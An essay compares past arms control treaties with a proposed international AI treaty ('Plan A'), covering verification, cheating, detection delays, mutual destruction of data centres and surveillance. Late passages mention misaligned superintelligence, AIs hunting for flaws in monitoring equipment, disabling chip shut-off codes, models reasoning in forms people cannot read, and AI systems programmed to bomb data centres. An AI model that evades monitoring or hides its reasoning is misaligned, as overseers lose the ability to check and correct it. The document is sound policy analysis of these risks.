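After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new battle fleets. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 846,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers if Britain scrapped 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. Half of the 30 American ships were still under construction, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), and Washington eventually gave up 771,000 tons. In February 1922 five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped most battleship construction for ten years and capped the size of each fleet:

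| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and cruisers to 10,000 tons each, but it did not limit the number of cruisers a navy could build, and it did not limit submarines at all.

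Each government had to tell the others the size of every new battleship and the date work on it began, but none had the right to inspect. This was enough to count battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, but it was a poor check on how much ships weighed. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons and passed them off as legal. The British confirmed this in 1936, when one of the cruisers, the Gorizia, needed repairs in their dockyard at Gibraltar. France openly exceeded its allowance for new battleships from 1935, arguing that Britain had just allowed Germany to rearm at sea. Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes* calls the treaty "something of a farce" and says the Americans and the British worked around its terms too.

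Japan left the treaty legally, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone at the close of 1936. In 1937 Japan began the first of its Yamato-class battleships, which were nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Japan built them in great secrecy to hide their guns and armour from British and American intelligence.

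It is hard to say how much of the restraint the Washington Naval Treaty caused. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that it mostly formalized decisions governments had already made. Congress wanted a balanced budget, and in 1919 Britain had told its forces to plan on ten years without a major war. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister behind Japan's plan for 16 new capital ships, admitted that Japan had no chance of building them. He accepted a lower ratio for Japan because he expected to lose a race against American shipyards and wanted to limit American shipbuilding. Competition then moved to cruisers, and Costlow thinks the treaty later slowed American and British rearmament.

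Others judge the treaty by its own aims. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presented it as an example of how rivals can all gain from naval limits. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) reports the historian John Jordan's argument that the treaty served all five powers fairly well, and objects that people who blame it for the Second World War expect too much of an agreement about ships. The signatories probably did gain. The three largest navies gave up some 70 existing or planned capital ships and avoided an expensive race for 14 years. But Japan kept to the treaty only as long as it preferred the limits to a race, and left as the danger of war was growing.

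### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and now has 189 parties. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, so it sacrificed little by signing.

In 1973 the Soviet leadership began a vast secret expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian drug company. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell the programme's history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government said the next year that it suspected a leak but could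 not prove it, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues proved the leak only in 1994, by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. It had run for about 16 years before he exposed it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

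That weakens the hope that whistleblowers will reveal a secret AI project. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each of 20,000 employees had a 1% chance of exposing it each year, as the earlier example assumed, about 200 would have done so annually. Most employees knew only their own part of the work and could not travel abroad. A modern scheme with rewards and asylum might do better, but if it depended on informants from a closed state, it could easily miss a project of a few dozen people.

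The convention probably helped to make germ weapons disreputable, and no state admits to having them today. It did not restrain the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme after signing. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company and defence secrets without catching cheats. According to Finke, the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia makes similar charges about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine.

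### New nuclear states

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

Iraq did sign, and its case shows the danger of checking only what a state declares. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret effort to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and checked the material Iraq had declared, while scientists worked on the weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after about ten years, when Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf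 War and they had far wider powers. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared places, though each state can decide whether to accept it.

Inspectors in North Korea found evidence of cheating, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still failed to stop the country from building a bomb. Chemical analysis of the first samples they took, in 1992, showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and in March 1993 gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to leave. A deal with the United States then froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, when the deal collapsed over a suspected uranium programme. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested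 a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning, but none was willing to go to war to stop the programme, and sanctions were not enough.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) surely explains some of that difference, but American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

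*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the best attempt so far to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They paired members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. But governments that want a bomb try to hide their intentions, so paired countries may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. CSIS still finds the result strong, because those differences would have to be quite large to reverse it.

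### Missiles

The American-Soviet treaties come closest to the bargain that AI negotiators have in mind, in which two rivals limit the weapons they rely on most. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a team stationed at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

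The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile around 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and, after five years of Russian denials, withdrew in 2019.

START, signed in 1991, limited each side's longer-range weapons to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

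In 1983, satellites also detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. The United States legally withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against attacks by terrorists and smaller states.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a mutual limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries discussed a successor. The six months passed without a negotiation. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia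 had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals. At the end of September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Accounts differ on how Washington treated the Russian offer. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) states that Trump turned it down. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, writes that Washington never formally answered, which he thinks offended the Russians more than a refusal would have.

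Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. The Arms Control Association points out that the five official nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

Lewis suggests that the United States, Russia and China each simply pledge to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers deployed, the limit New START set. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 in September 2022, when they last exchanged figures. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it filled every silo. None of them would have to dismantle anything, and satellites could check compliance. But the pledge would not limit warheads, and he thinks verifying a warhead limit would require inspections beyond any China has accepted.

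The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The end of the Cold War explains much of the fall. Costlow notes that President Reagan's approach to arms control barely changed between 1983 and 1987, while the Soviet Union gained a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to make a deal. But the treaties gave each side reliable figures about the other's arsenal for decades and made it safer to cut warheads. Anyone drafting an AI treaty with an expiry date should worry about how New START ended. Its limits lapsed after 15 years because the two governments had not agreed on a replacement, and the same would happen under Finke's five-year plan if the parties could not agree.

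### The ozone layer

In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research and cooperation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade. Later amendments required them to end nearly all use by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

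Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in CFCs with countries outside it. A government that stayed out would therefore have lost its main suppliers and customers, and eventually every country joined. A fund paid for by rich members has given developing countries several billion dollars to switch to substitutes. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline for ending CFC production, foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories.

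The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Each government reports its own production and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Investigators from a campaign group soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. Scientists had too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

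China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The violators were companies breaking Chinese law, so the central government had good reason to stop them once it knew. Exposure did not have that effect in Iraq or North Korea, where the government itself was cheating.

*Lessons for COP30* credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. It is also the treaty for which researchers can best estimate what would have happened otherwise, because the chemistry is well understood. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, CFC use kept growing by 3% a year, and two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The protocol almost certainly left the world much better off. Industry helped by developing substitutes, which made the switch far cheaper than companies had predicted.

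### How often treaties work

Five famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to find every quantitative evaluation of a treaty for a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, 82 of which reported results in enough detail to combine statistically.

Most of the treaties had not achieved their aims. According to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some may have done harm. For example, child labour increased after countries joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.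 Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties also did better when few countries had negotiated them, fewer than about five according to Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. He and Hoffman conclude that future treaties on these subjects are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Neither the incident channel between Washington and Beijing nor the Paris Call has any enforcement.

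The study is weaker evidence about arms control than its headline suggests. It covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out INF, START and New START, and would leave out an AI agreement between the United States and China alone. Finding no measurable effect also doesn't show that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may lack rigorous studies, and a treaty that prevented one nuclear war in a century would hardly appear in such data. To compare child labour with trade flows, the researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, which rises with both the size of the effect and the amount of data, so the combined figures are a better guide to whether treaties have an effect than to how large it is.

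The result on enforcement also needs caution, because states may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. In that case, the penalties would explain less of the compliance than they appear to. Still, the result is consistent with the Montreal Protocol, whose trade ban gave outsiders a reason to join. The Paris climate agreement has no comparable penalty. Only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted their new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due, and the United States has withdrawn twice, as Finke reports.

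### States that would have behaved anyway

Compliance records are hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to join. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries have no interest in a weapon and 10 want it badly. If the 90 sign a ban and the 10 refuse and build the weapon, compliance among members is perfect even though the treaty hasn't changed what any country does. CSIS's ideal test would be to assign countries to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at random, or to compare our history with one in which the treaty was never written, but neither is possible.

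The political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that some treaties mainly screen states, sorting the willing from the unwilling. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply published the same year, accepts that selection is a serious problem but contends that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it doesn't want a weapon, and the treaty may then stop its successor from pursuing one. CSIS describes such a case, in which new leaders regret the signature but find that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans.

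Selection probably makes past compliance too optimistic a guide to h for an AI halt, which would ask the leading states to give up something they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get. Selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Governments often write treaties about problems that are getting worse, so a treaty can look useless even when it has slowed the decline. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

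### How AI compares

Some of the conditions that helped earlier treaties are present for AI, but others are missing:

| | Can outsiders see it? | Civilian value | Time a cheat needs | Key states | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | None | About 4 years per ship | 5 | Mainly of the cost |
| Germ weapons | No | High for the laboratories | Perhaps months | 2 at first | Moderate |
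| New nuclear states | Partly | High for nuclear power | Years | Dozens | Strong |
| Long-range missiles | Yes | Little | Months to years | 2 | Strong |
| CFCs | Yes, in the air | High, but with substitutes | Decades to do great harm | The industrial countries at first | Strong by the late 1980s |
| Frontier AI | Large sites, but not the work inside them | Very high | Months | 2 at present | Uneven |

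Speed is the most worrying difference. The known cheats went undiscovered for a long time:

| Violation | Began | Exposed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight Italian cruisers | 1929 | 1936 | 7 |
| Soviet germ weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | 1981 | 1991 | 10 |
| Russian cruise missile | About 2008 | 2014 | 6 |
| CFC-11 production | 2012 | 2018 | 6 |

Detection takes nine years on average. In Gan's example of an AI pause, inspectors had a year to find a secret project at the start of the pause and less than six months two years later. If inspectors took nine years on average, with the same chance of success each month, they would find the project within the first year only 11% of the time. Deterrence required a 32% chance of detection in that example, and more in most of the others.

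The comparison is somewhat unfair to inspectors. No international inspectors were looking in four of the five cases, and in Iraq they were not allowed to look in the right buildings. Intelligence agencies often know about a violation before their governments announce it, as they may have done with the Russian missile. Inspectors caught North Korea within months of their first visit. The comparison also leaves out violations that inspections deterred. An AI treaty with resident inspectors could detect violations in much less than nine years, but it would have to be about ten times faster, using devices that engineers have not finished building.

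AI's civilian value is also an obstacle to a treaty, as treaty advocates acknowledge. In his talk, Scher pointed out that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that more useful AI systems are also more dangerous. He added that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion when governments restricted it, whereas Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion. That exaggerates the gap because it compares sales with a company's value, but Nvidia's sales in its 2025 financial year, about $130 billion, were still 13 times the CFC figure. More importantly, refrigerator makers could switch to another gas, while frontier AI has no substitute that does the same work without the danger.

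A ban on trade with non-members might work nearly as well for AI as it did for CFCs. Members could deny advanced chips to almost any country that refused to join, though not to China for long. Trade penalties are therefore better suited to getting smaller states to join than to making the United States and China comply.

The small number of states leading in AI is an advantage. The United States and China could settle the main terms between themselves, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles. Large negotiations tend to produce weak texts, as the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement recently showed. David Manheim, a treaty advocate who followed those talks closely, describes them in *What Exactly Would an International AI Treaty Say*. Governments agreed in 2021 that they urgently needed a pandemic agreement, but they did not agree on what they should have done about COVID or should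 do next time, so they ended up with mostly generic commitments.

Finke argues that governments gave IAEA inspectors unprecedented access to their nuclear plants because they shared a fear of nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in one. Finke assumes that the signatories of an AI treaty would be as worried as governments were in the 1960s, but Washington and Beijing have not publicly shown that much fear. Scher concedes that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A serious accident could change that quickly, as the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 changed how people saw CFCs.

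Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, would kill its owners too, so leaders who believed in the danger would have less reason to cheat on a treaty than any of the governments described here. He uses the old treaties only to show that governments have done similar things before, and does not claim that an AI treaty would be normal or easy.

It is fair to use earlier treaties this way, but an AI treaty would have to meet a higher standard of success. The NPT can survive its failure in North Korea because one more nuclear state does not end the world, but a single state that broke out of an AI treaty and built a misaligned superintelligence might. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate that an NPT member has a 1.14% chance of seeking the bomb in a given year. If members of an AI treaty tried to cheat at the same rate, and only two states could build superintelligence,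 there would be about a 20% chance that at least one of them tried within ten years. With ten such states, the chance would be 68%. Inspectors could still stop an attempt, but they would need to do so far less often if the treaty kept the number of capable states at two.

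## How a badly designed agreement could make matters worse

Some members may well break an AI treaty, so RF, the danger after an agreement fails, matters in practice. The running example uses 13% for RF, but nobody has measured it, and it depends heavily on the agreement's design. An agreement can also do harm even when every member complies. That harm counts towards RH if it makes a catastrophe more likely, and towards c if it takes another form, such as lost freedom or delayed medicines.

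### When only one side keeps its word

*AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, advises Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. If two governments accept limits and only one keeps its word, that government reorganises its companies, budgets and research around the limits. The other withdraws and builds what it likes, as Japan did with battleships, or stays in and cheats, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. In both cases the compliant government has weakened itself, and if the cheating is secret, it doesn't know that the other side has broken the agreement.

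R Street thinks AI is prone to this because cheating is easy and hard to detect. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capabilities, and a lawful research programme looks just like an unlawful one. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," it concludes. It also worries about who negotiates, since China sent diplomats instead of engineers to talks under President Biden, and it fears that Bessent's Treasury might agree to binding metrics because they would look like an achievement. It would accept regular dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, which is roughly what the two governments agreed in September.

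The argument is convincing for limits on research but less convincing for limits on large training runs, which need chips that inspectors can count. Counting FLOP is a fair equivalent of counting tons, although the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

The harm also depends on how long the honest side takes to notice and restart. If the United States had a seven-month lead, it could miss a secret Chinese programme running at full speed for half a year and still be slightly ahead. A hidden programme would have fewer chips and move more slowly. Negotiators can limit the damage by introducing restrictions in small steps that each side matches, and by releasing every member from them as soon as inspectors confirm a serious violation. Members could also keep chips and trained staff in reserve, but that would let everyone race faster if the agreement collapsed.

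A treaty can shift the balance of power even if nobody cheats. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that limits could in principle preserve every country's relative position, but he thinks that in practice democracies may well lose some or all of their lead. Plan A would shrink the American lead by design. In its scenario, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, and China can read every published algorithm. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would still have more computing power than China throughout, and that Chinese intelligence has probably stolen most of the algorithms already.

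*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if a race then resumed and China won it, the result could be a single global dictator. Forethought, the research group that published it, is broadly sympathetic to the plan and still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. The catastrophes covered by R0, RH and RF do not include a dictatorship that controls its AI, so a government that fears one has to count it under c.

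### A faster race after a collapse

Forethought's main criticism is that Plan A would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. From about 2030, the plan would hold back software just before AI could begin improving itself rapidly, while the world kept building data centres. If the deal broke down, the self-improvement would start on far more chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes such an "intelligence explosion" about five times faster. Two tenfold increases therefore make it 25 times faster, and four make it about 600 times faster. For an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030, the arithmetic gives:

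| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Dangerous algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would publish new ones and the participating governments would ban those they considered too dangerous. Anyone who cheated could then use all the banned methods at once. By the 2030s, more companies and countries would also have enough chips and software to start an intelligence explosion. Any of them might have superintelligence within a week of starting, and a government that suspected another of trying would be tempted to start one first.

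The speeds in the table are probably too high. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some work takes time however many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. Squeezing a year of progress into a day would mean finding a way around nearly every such delay immediately. But even if the explosion were only three times faster, a year would shrink to four months, and inspectors and diplomats would lose two thirds of their time to respond.

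How much this adds to RF depends on what would happen without a deal. Forethought notes that if the explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. But someone might put the danger at 10% because they expect a chip shortage to prevent any explosion. On that view, a deal that stockpiles chips and then collapses could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

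Suppose this person thinks a late collapse would raise the danger from 10% to 30%. With RH at 4% and c at 1%, the agreement would need an 81% chance of holding to be worthwhile. It would need only a 24% chance for a pessimist who puts RH at 15% and thinks a collapse would raise the danger from 50% to 60%. The risk of a late collapse is therefore a stronger objection for people who think the danger from AI is low today.

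### Destroying each other's data centres

Plan A proposes that, if the deal breaks down, each side destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. This would return both to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could send troops to seize the other's sites, where staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be nearly bloodless, whereas missiles aimed at data centres outside Washington could start a world war. If Canada or Mongolia refused,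 he thinks other countries would accept in return for money or influence over AI.

One of three challenges Forethought raises is detecting a violation quickly and reliably enough. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a delay of several days could let the violator finish it, or copy the model and the new algorithms elsewhere before losing the data centres. The violator might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but concedes that people trying to strengthen the equipment need to look for the same flaws. Kokotajlo would have data centres publish their activity as it happens, so that rival companies would see a violation immediately. That is much better than a monthly inspection, provided the violator has not already tampered with the reporting.

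Another challenge is destroying the data centres fast enough. A government planning to cheat could secretly disable the shut-off codes and prepare to fly in troops to defend its sites. Keeping its forces out of the host country and the surrounding region would help. A third AI power would make the agreement harder to enforce. If China could reach some European data centres that the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

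Forethought worries most that a government might not carry out its threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack could here stop it from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race from behind. Destroying them would also leave China further behind. In the 2040 scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if all that remained were the older chips both countries keep in storage, which neither can destroy.

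China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild. By then, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and resistance to this destruction would be far stronger. A new president also might not share the fears of the one who signed the agreement.

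*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that governments would lack a clear signal for when to destroy data centres. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who disagree with one another. They might also destroy data centres for other reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. Beijing, for its part, might fear an unstable American president. Since Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, governments would have few options between verbal protest and ruining both economies. The paper asks whether the plan would lead to regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

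China may also see no need to expose itself in this way. According to the critique, China is about eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. It argues that such a confident power would probably not accept an extremely invasive deal to avoid falling behind. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

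Kokotajlo agrees that the costs of destruction would be huge, and wants them to be, so that no government would resort to it over a tariff. He also accepts that governments might fail to act when they should. For example, after several years of the deal, a new president who favours AI might announce that American companies can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments might be unconvinced but find the case good enough to leave the data centres alone. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be better off than it is now, because researchers would have had extra years to work on safety, and governments that were really frightened would have acted. If the deal collapsed altogether, he says, things would be "at least not worse" than without it, which puts RF no higher than R0.

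This depends too much on governments being right about the danger. They might do nothing because the danger is small, because they have misjudged it, or because they cannot face the consequences of acting. The extra years of research would help in all these cases, but the added chips would do the most damage if the danger was real. Forethought suggests taking the decision away from people by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres of any country that breaks the deal. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin two economies. Governments that signed the deal because they could not yet trust AI would also have to trust it to launch an attack.

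### Holding back hardware instead

An agreement could avoid the build-up by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If the deal then collapsed, companies would first need time to build the extra hardware. Forethought leans towards starting this way, mainly because it is easier to reverse. Governments could build more chips later if they decided they needed them, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips they had already built.

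Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but has several reservations. An algorithm can't be uninvented. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, because the methods that keep current models under control may not work on them. Some safety methods also use extra computing power. Models that write out their reasoning in words may be less efficient than ones that reason in a form people cannot read, but this matters less when chips are plentiful. Better software is also easier for secret projects to steal than better hardware.

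Neither side claims to know which course is safer. But if letting software advance first proves to be a mistake, governments can build more hardware, which takes much less political courage than demolishing what they have. That is a good reason to limit chip production from the start, at least until somebody has shown that a rival's data centres can be shut down within hours.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

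Carlsmith's main worry about restraining AI is that it could concentrate power, especially internationally. Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but leaves building them to several competing manufacturers. An AI regulator could similarly examine a company's safety case (its argument that a new system is safe) without revealing the company's secrets to competitors.

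Rival countries have no neutral party to review their companies' safety cases. If an international body had to read an American company's safety case, the US government would assume that the company's secrets would reach China. The governments could instead share everything, as Plan A proposes, merge their work into one project, or let one country become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. In the last two cases, whoever decides what AI others may build also controls the most powerful AI. This happened in one of the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises, where the AIs were successfully aligned but the American president made himself dictator and divided the world with Xi.

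Plan A tries to prevent this by spreading AI widely. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Kokotajlo stresses that the plan has no global regulator, and argues that without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead is not enough to take over the world. Publishing how companies train their models would also make it harder to give a model a secret political agenda.

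Governments could adopt an agreement's controls and drop the rest. A reader of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that every plan has a close variant in which the people carrying it out also take power for themselves, and that those people would always prefer the variant. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that power shared by several governments, some of them democratic, is much better than power held by one dictator.

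The way people summarise the plan makes the partial version more likely. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, predicts that most people will never read the scenario and lists the five points they will discuss. The list includes monitoring compute and threatening to destroy it, but not the requirement to publish research. If politicians remember the same five points, they will enact the parts that give governments power and leave out the publication requirement, which lets the public watch what governments do.

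Some critics also say that tracking chips would require a global surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and buyers register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale. These controls cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but they haven't ended anyone's freedom. The essay estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average to the 95th percentile of industries by regulatory burden. Ordinary people could keep their laptops and phones, because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world.

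The essay concedes that banning new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. It also points out that AI companies already monitor their customers. OpenAI, for example, banned the account of a future mass shooter in Canada months before the attack, after about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to the text that most AI systems process. This is more intrusive than counting chips, and it could reveal almost everything in a world where people run businesses and political campaigns with AI. The plan includes promises not to store some conversations, but nothing that would force a government to honor them. One reader replied that the US government can already, in theory, watch what people type into commercial chatbots. Another answered that officials currently have to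 go through the company, and that direct access to the hardware would be a serious escalation.

Policing research would be more intrusive still. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on algorithms much scarier than the checks needed for chips. The threat to privacy therefore depends mostly on what a treaty limits. Enforcing limits on research requires watching people, whereas inspectors can do most of their work on chips and large training runs at a few thousand buildings.

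Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and including clauses that end an institution's powers after a set time. Such expiry clauses conflict with safety, because the treaty's limits on AI might lapse while AI is still dangerous. Negotiators could resolve this by letting inspectors' access to private data expire while the limits continue.

### Work that moves out of sight

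A treaty applies most strongly to developers that declare themselves. Researchers and chips could move to a military laboratory, a country outside the agreement or a company that ignores it. Outside evaluators would probably never see the work, and the people doing it could not discuss safety problems openly. Careless companies would also do a larger share of the remaining work, because the careful ones would have stopped.

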